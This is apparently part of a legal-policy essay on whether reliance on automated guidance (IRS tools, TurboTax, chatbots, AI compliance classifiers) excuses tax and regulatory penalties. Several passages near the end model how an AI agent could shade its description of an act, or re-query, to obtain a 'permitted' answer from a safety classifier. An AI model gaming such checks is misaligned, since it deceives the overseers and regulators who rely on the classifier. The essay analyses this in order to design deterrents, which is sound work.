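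Blank and Osofsky chose their examples to show what can go wrong, so they don't give an error rate. The agencies didn't have one either, and mostly measured user satisfaction and how often the tool failed to answer. A tool can improve on the second measure by answering questions it should have passed to a person.

### A deduction that the law does not allow

*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025), an essay on Blank and Osofsky's later book, examines the book's main example. A recent graduate with a job at a large company is considering an MBA, but can afford it only if the cost is tax deductible. The Interactive Tax Assistant asks whether the expense relates to a business or employment that was "already established" when the course began. The graduate has a job, so they reply "yes". After a few more questions, the tool answers that the cost is deductible.

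Further down, the same answer adds that under the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, employees can no longer deduct educational expenses. This overrides the earlier answer for this user, but it looks like an afterthought. In the 2023 article, Blank and Osofsky tell a similar story about a car salesperson. The tool gave an unqualified yes on MBA costs, although courts had ruled both ways.

Suppose the graduate, who pays tax at 22%, deducts $20,000 of tuition and reduces their tax bill by $4,400. If the IRS audits the return and rejects the deduction, the graduate owes the $4,400 plus interest, and may also owe a penalty. The usual penalty for negligence is 20% of the unpaid tax, or $880 here.

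| Argument | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The IRS must honor its tool's answer | Fails, because informal guidance cannot change tax law |
| The IRS gave erroneous written advice, so section 6404(f) cancels the penalty | Probably fails, because a notice with the answer states that it is not the kind of written advice the section covers |
| There was a "reasonable basis" for the deduction | Fails if it rests on the tool alone, because the regulations list the sources that count and the tool is not one of them |
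| The graduate had "reasonable cause" and acted in "good faith" | Might succeed, because reliance on the tool is one relevant fact |

The last argument could save the graduate $880, but nothing removes the $4,400. Even that argument is uncertain, because the Tax Court rejected it when a lawyer claimed to have relied on a tax form's instructions. But the IRS's internal manual lets staff cancel penalties when someone relied on wrong spoken advice, so a taxpayer who got the same answer from an IRS employee by phone might have a clearer route to relief than one who used the tool the IRS recommends.

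It is reasonable for the graduate to owe the tax, since other employees can't deduct their degrees either. The penalty is much harder to defend, because the graduate asked the IRS and followed the answer.

The graduate may also be stuck with a degree they would not otherwise have bought. Cauble thinks this makes the case for relief stronger than if they had asked only when filling in the tax return. Someone who asks that late has usually lost only a tax saving they were never entitled to, although they may have spent the money by the time the IRS wants it back. The IRS makes a similar distinction for letter rulings, its formal written answers to individual taxpayers. It may revoke a ruling retroactively if the transaction was already complete when the taxpayer asked. By this reasoning, an AI agent that consults a classifier before acting has a stronger case for relief than one that asks afterward.

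### What Blank and Osofsky recommended

Blank and Osofsky recommend two levels of protection. If a tool gives everyone the same statement, they think people who reasonably rely on it should be able to hold the agency to it. If the answer depends on what the user enters, they would protect the user only from penalties, because the answer is no better than the information entered and people could enter false information to get the answer they want. Under this proposal, the graduate would keep the $880 but still owe the $4,400.

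A classifier's answer depends on how the agent describes the act, so it would fall into the second group. But Cauble questions where the line is. The Interactive Tax Assistant accepts only fixed replies, so the IRS can work out every possible answer before releasing it. She thinks this makes the tool more like a printed flowchart than personal advice. For a letter ruling, by contrast, the taxpayer has to disclose all the relevant facts, and the IRS can respond to anything unusual.

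When a classifier accepts a free-form description, the agent can include every fact that might matter, as a taxpayer can when requesting a letter ruling. That makes relying on the answer more reasonable. But the provider can't check every possible answer in advance, the way the IRS can with a decision tree, so it is riskier for an agency to promise to stand by the answers. Relief limited to penalties suits this kind of classifier fairly well, because the agency doesn't have to treat an illegal act as legal.

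In June 2022, ACUS adopted 20 recommendations based on the study, but protection from penalties was not among them, according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025). In *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), ACUS instead asks agencies to "consider whether, or under what circumstances" good-faith reliance should be a defense, and to announce their position prominently. It also recommends that an agency tell users if it believes it can depart from its tool's answers, and that it give them a dated written record of the exchange.

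An agency could follow this advice fully by considering protection for users, refusing it and announcing the refusal. The official summary in the Federal Register (2022) describes one aim as ensuring that people do not rely on automated guidance "to their detriment". This treats reliance mainly as something for users to avoid, although the tools are meant to help people decide what to do.

The written record may be the more useful part because it would help an operator prove what answer its agent received. UNC School of Law reports that some agencies have since improved their records and disclaimers.

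### Disclaimers that people misread

Warning users that they can't rely on an answer is easier than protecting them. In *Disclaimers*, Cauble doubts that current warnings work. The Interactive Tax Assistant's warning says that its answers are not "written advice in response to a specific written request" under section 6404(f). Few people without legal training would know that this concerns penalties. Another IRS tool, for a low-income workers' credit, has a clearer notice accepting no liability for its estimates. Many IRS publications have no disclaimer.

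Cauble (2026) surveyed 2,191 American adults for *Non-Experts’ Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*. Each read about a taxpayer who consulted an IRS publication, the Interactive Tax Assistant or the telephone helpline. Depending on the group, 29% to 95% of respondents interpreted the guidance in a way that was at least potentially inconsistent with tax law. In every group, more than half of those respondents were very or extremely confident in their interpretation.

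In two of the scenarios, the tool's answer was too favorable to the taxpayer. In one, 36% of respondents thought the taxpayer would not face a penalty, and in the other 49% did. The figures for publications and the helpline were similar. One respondent asked about the IRS, "If they're not responsible for the advice they provide what's the point?" Cauble replies that clear guidance may still lead more people to the right answer than no guidance would, but she is less sure this is true for questions that depend heavily on individual facts.

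An AI agent would probably understand a reference to section 6404(f) better than most of these respondents did. A disclaimer would therefore warn the agent more effectively, but it would also do more to weaken a later claim of reliance. If a regulator attaches the same disclaimer to every answer, an agent that takes it seriously can't tell which answers are doubtful. Blank and Osofsky suggest a more useful warning that would appear only when the law is unsettled or courts disagree with the agency, and would link to the conflicting decisions.

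### Exceptional cases

Cauble argues that automated guidance handles unusual cases badly. Blank and Osofsky describe a user who is entitled to deduct the cost of a home health aide but gets the opposite answer from the tax tool. They suspect that the IRS chose an answer that is right for most people. A user with a good lawyer can recognize that their case is different, but other users may not, so the mistakes mostly harm people who have nobody else to ask.

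Part of the problem is that the tool asks legal questions that sound like ordinary ones. Case law governs whether a business is "already established" and whether a scholarship is payment for services. A legal classifier could make the same mistake by asking the retailer's agent whether the customers had consented. The agent might answer "yes" because the customers had bought something before, and the classifier would then permit the campaign based on the agent's legal error. It would be better to ask what the customers had agreed to.

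Exceptions also make it hard to identify dishonest users. An aspiring model who deducts the cost of cosmetic teeth may have believed the tool, or may have suspected that the answer wasn't meant for them. Cauble points out that the letter ruling procedure largely avoids this problem. A taxpayer who leaves out a relevant fact loses the ruling's protection, even if the omission was innocent.

She concludes that letting people underpay their tax because of a wrong answer is probably untenable, but she finds it unsatisfying to leave honest users without a solution. She would prefer better guidance, some of it from people, though she accepts that this is unlikely while the IRS is losing staff.

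### Whether protection would make agencies withdraw their tools

In *Richmond*, the U.S. Supreme Court worried that the government would give less advice if it had to stand by what it said. That concern applies to automated tools too, and agencies already feel some of this pressure. Blank and Osofsky's *How Should the Government's Automated Legal Guidance Evolve?* suggests that the IRS keeps its disclaimer vague to avoid both misleading people about whether they can rely on its answers and scaring them away. If agencies withdrew their tools, many people would probably ask a commercial chatbot instead.

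Some officials told Blank and Osofsky that users do not really rely on agencies' automated tools. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Point-and-Click Government*, Hickman calls this view "willfully blind", because agencies build the tools for ordinary people who take the answers at face value. She thinks agencies should at least waive penalties for people who can show that they relied on a tool. Blank and Osofsky add that agencies may write answers more carefully if those answers have consequences.

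The worry is much more serious if protection covers the whole debt. In the MBA example, waiving the penalty costs the government $880, and it still collects the $4,400. Losses of that size are unlikely to make an agency shut down a tool that saves it millions of phone calls, unless the same mistake affects a very large number of people. The agency might still add more caveats to the tool's answers, but that would be an improvement where the law is uncertain.

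A government may also withdraw a tool without having promised its users anything, as New York City did with its business chatbot. The city launched the chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. Unlike Emma, it composed its answers with generative AI, so staff did not approve each one. In March 2024 the news outlet The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York City.

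The city added stronger warnings and left the chatbot running. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut it down, calling it unusable and a waste of money. Those problems were enough to end it, even without a safe harbor that would have made its mistakes expensive.

The city could have offered little protection to employers who relied on the tips answer, because state law prohibits employers from taking tips and a city cannot waive a state penalty. Any protection that also blocked the workers' claims would have made waiters bear the loss from the city's mistake.

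### When a letter is not a decision

An Australian case raises the possibility that an automated answer has no official standing. A taxpayer, Pintarich, owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum in tax and interest. In 2014 an officer entered some information into a computer system, which generated a letter from a template. The letter said the Office would accept about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest, if he paid by the end of January 2015. Pintarich paid on time. The Office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest.

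In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled against Pintarich by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind and then express it. The letter looked like a decision, but the officer had never decided to waive the interest, so there was no decision for him to enforce.

Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought the legal meaning of "decision" had to change as computers took over more of the process, and that officials should not be able to disown a clear statement by pointing to what they had privately thought. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of official statements in *Cox v. Louisiana*, where the police chief's unspoken intention made no difference.

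The majority's reasoning would be a serious problem for a regulator's classifier, because no official forms a view about the retailer's text campaign. The problem matters most if the "permitted" answer is meant to grant permission that the regulator can give or refuse. If the answer only describes the law, the retailer can argue that it relied on a statement, without having to prove that anyone made a decision. Legislators can also settle the matter in advance, as Australia's Migration Act does by treating certain decisions made by computer programs as the minister's own.

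### When the police rely on a wrong record

American courts have been more forgiving when the police were the ones relying on a computer. In 1991 officers in Phoenix stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. Their computer showed a warrant for his arrest, so they arrested him, searched his car and found marijuana. A court had canceled the warrant 17 days earlier, but it was still in the computer, apparently because court staff had failed to report the change.

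Courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained through an unlawful search. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court let the prosecution use marijuana that police found after a computer record wrongly showed a warrant for the suspect's arrest. The Court reasoned that exclusion is meant to deter police misconduct, and that it would deter neither the officers, who had reasonably trusted the record, nor court clerks, who had no stake in convicting anyone. *Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this approach to an isolated mistake in the police's own records.

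*Pintarich* and *Evans* look unfair together, because a taxpayer who trusted the state's computer lost, while police officers who trusted one kept their evidence. The cases come from different countries and concern different questions, so they don't formally conflict, but one principle might still explain both.

One possible principle is that a computer's mistake never changes what the law requires, but may be a reason not to impose a sanction. Pintarich wanted to be free of a debt, and the error did not cancel it. In *Evans* the error spared the police the usual consequence of an unlawful search, but it did not revive the warrant or make the arrest lawful. Applied to the MBA graduate, this principle would leave the tax in place and cancel the penalty, as Blank and Osofsky recommend. It would also spare the retailer its $5 million penalty without affecting its customers' claims. On this view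 the two cases are compatible with each other, but not with penalizing someone for following an agency's own tool.

The comparison with the police has limits. Excluding evidence can let a guilty person go free, so courts have a reason to avoid it that doesn't apply to fines. Officers at a roadside also have to act quickly, whereas a taxpayer may have months to get a second opinion. An AI agent may act even faster than the police, but it can check the published law just as fast.

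The Court did not give the police unlimited protection, either. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately in *Evans* that officers could not reasonably rely on a record system that had no mechanism to ensure its accuracy and routinely led to false arrests. A similar limit would suit a safe harbor for agents that rely on classifiers. A restaurant that relied on New York's chatbot in the first weeks after its launch would have had a much better case for avoiding a penalty than one that relied on it after the press had reported its mistakes.

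## Reliance on lawyers, tax software and chatbots

An operator that consults a private classifier is more like a client whose lawyer misread the law, or a taxpayer whose software gave the wrong answer, because it has no official statement to rely on. American courts have dealt with both kinds of mistake and sometimes spare people who followed the advice honestly and carefully, but they have only begun to consider reliance on chatbots.

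### How advice of counsel works

A defendant who raises advice of counsel claims that a lawyer said the conduct was legal. In most American criminal cases, this is only evidence that the defendant lacked the state of mind the crime requires, not a separate defense. In *Williamson v. United States* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court approved a jury instruction that a man who tells his lawyer all the facts and honestly follows the advice is not guilty of a crime that requires willful and unlawful intent, even if the advice is wrong.

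Courts word the requirements differently, but the defendant usually needs evidence that it

1. asked for the advice before acting,
2. told the lawyer every material fact, meaning every fact that could have changed the answer,
3. actually followed the advice, and
4. believed in good faith that the advice was correct.

The prosecutor must still prove guilty intent beyond a reasonable doubt. In this respect the defendant is better off than one who relied on an official, since many courts make that defendant prove the whole defense.

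The advice is no defense where the offense requires no guilty intent. Suppose a statute sets a penalty of $500 for every advertising text sent without consent, and $1,500 if the violation was willful. If the retailer's lawyer had wrongly approved the 10,000 messages, the lawyer's letter might reduce the penalty from $15 million to $5 million. The retailer would still owe the $5 million, and the customers could still claim compensation.

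A defendant could use a private classifier's "permitted" answer in the same way, because an honest belief doesn't have to come from a lawyer. But jurors may find it less convincing than a lawyer's opinion, especially if the provider's terms state that its answers are not legal advice.

### The loss of confidentiality

Attorney-client privilege normally lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer secret. A defendant who raises an advice-of-counsel defense gives up the privilege on that subject, because it would be unfair to show the jury a helpful letter and hide the doubtful ones. A company may have to hand over years of emails, so it sometimes decides the defense is not worth raising.

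People who ask a public chatbot legal questions may have no privilege to give up. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When he learned he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defenses. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these chats, and his lawyers argued they were privileged.

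In *United States of America v. Heppner* (February 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the argument that Heppner's chats with Claude were privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use it, and he had accepted a privacy policy that let Anthropic disclose his chats to others, including regulators. Sending the chats to his lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. He also lost the privilege over any information from his lawyers that he had typed into Claude.

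The ruling does not cover every use of AI. The law firm Venable, in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), criticizes commentators who concluded that using AI automatically waives privilege. Rakoff left open whether a chatbot might count as a lawyer's agent when a client uses it on the lawyer's instructions. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* says that courts may treat business tools differently when those tools come with promises of confidentiality. It contrasts the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where the court protected material prepared for litigation with AI's help. Tax Controversy 360's *AI platforms and privilege* (2026) advises company tax departments to use closed internal systems where possible and to agree on their practices with counsel.

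An operator could follow that advice by having its lawyers set up and supervise the classifier. But a court might still doubt that thousands of automatic queries a day are requests for legal advice rather than ordinary business records. If they are business records, a retailer probably can't keep a classifier's "forbidden" answer private, although it can usually keep a lawyer's warning against a campaign private by not raising the defense.

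### A stricter rule in European competition law

Advice protects a company much less when it breaks EU competition law. Schenker and other freight companies in Austria had agreed on prices. An Austrian court had classified their arrangement as a minor cartel, which national law allowed, and a law firm had advised that it was lawful. In *Schenker* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that breaks EU competition law cannot escape a fine on the ground that a lawyer's advice, or a national competition authority's decision, misled it about the law.

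The Court reasoned that a company is at fault if it must have known that its conduct restricted competition, whether or not it knew the rules prohibited this. National authorities also had no power to declare that an agreement complied with EU law, so their decisions could not give companies a legitimate expectation that it did. The Court accepted that an authority may decide not to impose a fine in exceptional cases, for example when a company helps to expose a cartel.

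Under this rule, a "permitted" answer would give little protection to an agent that sets prices in Europe, even if a national authority ran the classifier. The rule is easier to defend for price-fixing, where companies know they are limiting competition, than for a technical question about consent to text messages.

### Professional advice and tax penalties

American tax law is more lenient. Many tax penalties apply even without guilty intent, but the IRS must cancel them if the taxpayer had reasonable cause, which can include relying on professional advice.

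*United States v. Boyle* (1985) sets the main limit on reliance. Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's estate, hired a lawyer to file its tax return. The lawyer's office left the deadline off its calendar and filed three months late. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a penalty of about $17,000, because it takes no special training to find out a deadline and make sure that someone meets it.

The Court distinguished this from advice on a question of tax law, such as whether any tax is due. Most taxpayers cannot recognize a mistake in such advice, and expecting them to get a second opinion would defeat the purpose of consulting an expert. An operator whose agent forgets to file a form is therefore in Boyle's position. The operator has a better argument if the agent asked whether the form was necessary and received a wrong answer.

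In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court set out a test for relying on advice. The adviser must be a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance, the taxpayer must provide the necessary and accurate information, and the taxpayer must actually rely in good faith on the adviser's judgment. The doctors in that case failed the test. They had claimed deductions for life insurance plans on the advice of people who sold the insurance, and the court warned against relying on advisers with an obvious conflict of interest.

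A taxpayer may need a lot of evidence to show that relying on an adviser was reasonable. Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (2026) describes a family that relied on a consulting firm when claiming tax credits for research. The firm, which the family's longtime accountants had recommended, had more than 12 years of experience and employed tax lawyers, including one who specialized in agriculture. It spent three years on its study and had open access to the family company's records. The Tax Court accepted that the family had relied on the advice reasonably and in good faith.

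### When the adviser is software

Taxpayers have also tried to blame tax software, usually without success. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), a man blamed TurboTax for mistakes in his return. The Tax Court upheld the penalty because he had not shown that the errors came from anything but his own carelessness, and it said that tax software is only as good as the information entered into it.

In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), by contrast, the Tax Court canceled the penalty. Kurt Olsen had received an unfamiliar form reporting income from an estate and bought a more advanced version of his usual software to handle it. He entered the information incorrectly, and the software's checks did not catch the mistake. The court excused him because this was an isolated mistake by someone who had tried to get his return right. Since Olsen had made the error himself, the court did not have to decide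 whether a wrong legal answer from software is an excuse. It decided the case under a simplified procedure whose rulings do not serve as precedent.

The auction house in *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest v. Commissioner* (2025) had to report cash payments of more than $10,000. After the IRS penalized it for missing reports in 2014, it bought software to track the payments. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information-reporting failures*, the company filed 116 reports for 2016 but failed to file at least 266 others, and the IRS penalized it $118,140. The company suggested that the software had malfunctioned.

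The Tax Court rejected the IRS's "blanket assertion" that a software malfunction can never be reasonable cause, as the law firm Gray Reed notes in *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025). But the court upheld the penalty because the company had not proved that the software failed, and it was unclear whether the supposed failure was in preparing the reports or in filing them. The company also lacked controls that would have revealed the problem, and the court thought the drop in reports since 2014 should have alerted the company.

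The accountant Steve Hamilton objects that the IRS treated a business that had tried to comply like one that had never cared. The complaint is fair about the size of the penalty, but the court's point about controls would apply well to classifiers. If a classifier normally blocks 8% of an operator's plans and the rate suddenly drops to 1%, a careful operator would look for the cause before relying on more "permitted" answers.

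The closest case to a classifier wrongly answering "permitted" is *Huang v. United States of America* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Jiaxing Huang received gifts from her parents abroad in 2015 and 2016. TurboTax's advice to people who had received money was that "no matter how much or how little, you don't report anything," which was wrong for large gifts from abroad. Huang filed the missing forms soon after she learned about them in 2018, and the IRS charged her about $91,000 in penalties, which it later reduced to roughly $36,500.

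Huang sued for a refund, arguing that TurboTax was a competent professional under the *Neonatology* test. The government replied that the same court had rejected a TurboTax excuse in 2018. The judge pointed out that the earlier ruling came after the parties had presented their evidence, whereas Huang only had to state a plausible claim. He let her reasonable-cause claim proceed, citing the software's advice, her prompt correction and the obscurity of the rule. He did not decide that TurboTax was a competent professional or that she should get her money back.

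In *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), the same court considered a similar penalty of $71,777 for unreported wedding gifts from China. The IRS conceded that Jinming Zhang's reasonable-cause claim should go forward. She had also used TurboTax, but the court did not record that the software had misled her, only that she hadn't known about the form.

None of these rulings finally excused a taxpayer because software had misstated the law. *Huang* at least leaves the possibility open.

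### Advice from chatbots

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, a part of the IRS that helps taxpayers in disputes with the agency, tells them not to rely solely on AI-generated tax advice and to consult a qualified professional if necessary (*Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, 2024, updated January 2026). It cites a Washington Post test in which two tax companies' chatbots gave inaccurate or irrelevant first answers to as many as half of 16 complex questions.

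The tax lawyer Robert Wood goes further in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause* (2026). He writes that, in the IRS's view, reliance on AI advice is unlikely to count as reasonable unless a tax professional has vetted it, so penalties for relying on unvetted advice would stand. The IRS's page does not discuss penalties, so this is better read as Wood's prediction, a plausible one, of how the IRS will behave. In a report on tax problems in 2025, the Taxpayer Advocate Service counted more than 32,000 penalties, worth $162 million, for improper claims linked to advice on social media. Many of the penalized taxpayers had refused a chance to correct their returns.

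The IRS has been stricter with professionals who use AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* reports that professionals must be able to judge whether AI output is suitable. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility Issues Guidelines on AI Use* adds that they must independently verify AI-generated projections and citations before using them in written advice, and that relying on a system with opaque logic may itself be unreasonable. Taxpayers don't have these duties, but a court could well ask why a large company's agent should be free to trust a chatbot without checking its answer when a tax professional is not.

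Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT to identify humanities grants related to diversity, and the government then canceled grants. When recipients sued, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. A federal court in New York rejected that argument in May 2026. According to the SDNY Blog, the judge answered that the officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, and that nobody had meaningfully reviewed the reasoning.

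The law firm Sidley, in *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement*, treats the decision as a lesson for companies too. But the case was a constitutional one about the officials' own choices, not about someone who had honestly asked whether an act was legal. The decision would matter most to an operator that told its classifier what to look for.

### Whether a private classifier is a competent adviser

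If the retailer's agent had consulted a private classifier, most of the usual requirements would be easy to meet. The agent asked before sending the messages, disclosed the relevant facts and acted on the answer, and its records can prove this. A court would still have to check that the description was complete and that the agent had not kept asking until it got a "permitted" answer. The classifier's competence would be harder to establish.

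Courts judge human advisers by signs such as qualifications, experience and reputation, which are less reliable evidence of a model's competence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, but Purushothama and colleagues found that its verdict on the same insurance dispute often changed with the wording of the question. A person who passes the exam can usually be trusted to notice that two differently worded questions are the same. A model's competence therefore has to be judged by its measured performance on the kind of question the agent asked.

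The agent's own ability also matters. *Boyle* protects people who follow legal advice because most of them can't tell when it is wrong, and tax regulations take into account the taxpayer's education and experience. Since the retailer's agent can check the published law quickly, a court could reasonably expect more of it than of Huang, who was not a tax expert.

How much checking is reasonable should also depend on what is at stake. Suppose 1.2% of a classifier's permits are wrong and regulators catch every violation. The expected penalty for the retailer's campaign is then 1.2% of $5 million, or $60,000. A $2,000 lawyer's review would pay for itself if it caught more than one in 30 of the classifier's mistakes. For a single message with a $500 penalty, the expected loss is $6, and the same review would cost far more than it could save.

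Having a lawyer approve the larger plans would also bring the operator closer to relying on ordinary professional advice. Even that may not protect the operator, because courts may still have to decide whether reliance on an accountant who used AI counts as reasonable cause, as Gray Reed observes.

### Published error rates in place of a license

The Taxpayer Advocate Service writes that advisers traditionally earned credibility through "education, licensure, or demonstrated performance." A classifier can't earn a law degree, but its provider can demonstrate its performance by publishing error rates. Few clients know how often their lawyer is wrong, and a license shows only that the lawyer once met a minimum standard, so published error rates could be more informative than a license.

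A single published miss rate can mislead, though. Suppose a provider tests its classifier on 2,000 forbidden acts. Of these, 1,900 are simple violations, such as missing product labels, and the classifier permits 38 of them. The other 100 are advertising campaigns without valid consent, and it permits 62. The provider can truthfully advertise a 5% miss rate, although the classifier permits most campaigns like the retailer's. A useful rate would have to be specific to the relevant class of acts.

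Publishing a high error rate also weakens the operator's excuse. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) mentions a Loyola University Chicago study in which chatbots got a simple tax question wrong two-thirds of the time. Newer models may do much better, but anyone who relied on a chatbot after seeing such a figure for it would find it hard to claim ordinary care. A low error rate would support the operator's claim, particularly if lawyers made more mistakes on the same test.

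A license makes lawyers accountable in ways that error rates can't replace. Licensed lawyers owe duties to their clients and can lose their right to practice, and Rakoff relied partly on this in holding that no privilege can exist between a user and Claude. A provider that publishes low error rates may lose nothing when an answer is wrong. Independently measured rates still seem a good substitute for a license when the only question is whether an operator behaved reasonably, but they are a weaker reason to grant providers the other privileges of a profession.

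### Classifiers that the operator built, tuned or pays for

Paid advice can be reliable. Clients pay their lawyers, and companies regularly take advice from lawyers they employ. Advice is less reliable when the payment depends on the answer. A classifier provider that charges one cent per query has little direct reason to favor either answer, but one that charges ten cents for "permitted" and nothing for "forbidden" has the sort of conflict that the court warned about in *Neonatology*.

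An operator that builds its own classifier will know more about its weaknesses than one that buys a classifier. If the operator's engineers tested the classifier and found that it missed 62 of 100 illegal campaigns, the operator could not claim to have trusted it in good faith, even if nobody in marketing had seen the results. A home-built classifier could still deserve some weight if the operator's lawyers helped design it and an outsider tested it.

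Tuning is harder to judge because operators often have a good reason for it, such as a classifier that blocks too many receipts and delivery notices. But correcting this can let more forbidden acts through, as the second stage of Anthropic's auto mode did. An operator that makes a similar change has partly chosen the answers it will receive, much as the officials did in the grants case. A sensible rule would let operators make a classifier stricter at any time but require an independent test after any change that makes it more lenient.

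The agent and the classifier may also run on the same underlying model. The classifier could then easily repeat the agent's misreading of the law, and the retailer would have received little independent advice. An operator in this position should have to show what the classifier added, such as access to recent court decisions or instructions that had measurably reduced its errors.

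## Making protection depend on a faithful description of the act

Even an independent and well-tested classifier evaluates only the act that the agent describes. The Tax Court remarked in *Bunney* that tax software is only as good as the information entered into it, and the same is true of classifiers. If a safe harbor protects everyone who receives a "permitted" answer, an operator with an illegal plan can get protection by describing a slightly different plan.

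### When telling the truth pays

Suppose an operator knows that its act is forbidden, but will refrain if the classifier answers "forbidden". The act would earn it b, after any compensation it expects to pay. If the operator describes the act truthfully, the classifier wrongly permits it with probability m, so the operator earns mb on average. Slanting the description, for example by leaving out an awkward detail, raises that probability to m′.

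Now suppose that protection requires a faithful description, one that includes every material fact and matches what the agent then does. Let q be the chance that a regulator catches the forbidden act, d the chance that the regulator then proves the misdescription, and s the sanction. An operator that shades the facts gains m′(b − qds) on average. Telling the truth pays at least as well when mb ≥ m′(b − qds), which rearranges to

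qds ≥ b(1 − m/m′)

Suppose, for example, that b is 100, s is 2,000, and regulators catch half of all forbidden acts. The classifier permits 11% of forbidden acts when agents describe them truthfully and 50% when agents describe them misleadingly. An operator whose agent is truthful then earns 11 on average.

| Chance of proving the misdescription (d) | Average gain from shading |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
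| 5% | 25 |
| 7.8% | 11 |
| 10% | 0 |

A fairly small chance of proof is enough to deter lying here because the sanction is 20 times the gain. If regulators caught only 10% of forbidden acts, d would have to reach 39%. If d is zero, the operator always gains by lying, however large the sanction. Unconditional protection has the same effect, because the operator keeps it even after a regulator proves the lie.

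The assumption that the operator holds back after a "forbidden" answer is reasonable in this example, since acting without a permit would earn 100 and cost 1,000 on average. But if the expected sanction, qs, is less than b, the operator will act anyway and wants the permit only for protection from the sanction. A permit it gets by telling the truth saves it qs, and one it gets by shading the facts saves it (1 − d)qs. Telling the truth is then the better choice only if d is at least 1 − m/m′, or 78%. Slightly higher fines don't help, because they also make the permit more valuable. An extra penalty for misdescription would lower the threshold, to 39% if operators that shaded the facts paid double.

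Many operators will not know whether their plans are legal. They have another reason to describe those plans truthfully, because a flattering description gets them an answer about a different act.

### How the law polices descriptions

The IRS's rules for letter rulings are among the most demanding. The 2026 version, in the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), requires a complete statement of the facts, including the business reasons for the transaction, and copies of the relevant contracts. Taxpayers must discuss the material facts in the request itself, so they can't disclose a damaging one only in an attachment. The IRS also strongly encourages them to cite legal authorities against their position. The taxpayer, not a representative, must declare under penalty of perjury that the request contains all the relevant facts. For a company, an officer with personal knowledge of the facts must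 sign the declaration.

An IRS examiner later checks whether the facts were accurate and whether the taxpayer carried out the transaction substantially as proposed. If the taxpayer misstated or omitted a controlling fact, or the facts had materially changed by the time of the transaction, the IRS revokes the ruling retroactively. If the IRS made the mistake, it generally revokes the ruling only for the future, provided the taxpayer asked beforehand and relied on the ruling in good faith and the law has not changed. Ezel's *IRS revokes a 2019 investment-tax-credit ruling, but only going forward* describes a recent example. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Annual Procedural Updates* (2025) reports that for rulings on employee plans, the IRS will now also generally keep the taxpayer's fee if it later discovers an omission that would have led it to decline to rule.

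CustomsMobile's *Advisory Opinions* reproduces the shorter rules of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. A company that wants advice on a planned course of action must name the companies involved and state all the facts it "believes to be material". The Commission promises not to proceed against a company that follows its advice in good faith, but only if the company presented all the relevant facts "fully, completely, and accurately". A company can therefore submit a proper request and still lose protection because it overlooked a relevant fact. The promise also covers only advice from the Commission itself, so the Commission can still take action against a company that followed advice from its staff.

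English courts impose a similar condition on legitimate expectation. In *MFK Underwriting* (1990), a case about a change in the tax authority's practice, Lord Justice Bingham held that a taxpayer seeking a ruling must "put all his cards face upwards on the table". He reasoned that fairness "is not a one-way street", in words that *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn* quotes. The barrister Frank Mitchell (2018), in *The Quick Guide to Legitimate Expectation in Tax Cases*, lists what the taxpayer must do:

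- give full details of the transaction
- say what ruling they want
- make plain that they want a fully considered ruling
- say how they intend to use it

A classifier's provider could deal with most of this by stating in its terms of service that every answer is carefully considered and that operators may act on it. The operator would still have to give full details of the act.

A letter can fail this test even if it discloses a great deal. In *Medical Protection Society Ltd v HM Revenue & Customs* (2009), the claimant was a society that supported doctors facing legal claims and paid foreign lawyers to defend them. In 1998 it asked the tax authority to confirm that it owed no value added tax on the lawyers' services. The society gave eight reasons in its letter, mostly to show that the lawyers really worked for the doctors. It also disclosed that doctors generally had to agree not to take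 steps without its consent. The authority confirmed that no tax was due.

Years later, the authority learned from the society's guidelines for its lawyers that the society instructed the lawyers, could choose an expert witness against a doctor's wishes, and received the lawyers' recommendations before the doctor did. The authority withdrew its ruling and demanded about £5.8 million for the previous three years. Mr Justice Sales upheld the demand because the letter had portrayed the doctors as "in the driving seat" when the society was really in control. The society argued that it had compared itself to an insurer and that insurers usually control such claims. Sales replied that officials should not have to infer how an arrangement works in practice. He did not need to find that the society had meant to mislead anyone.

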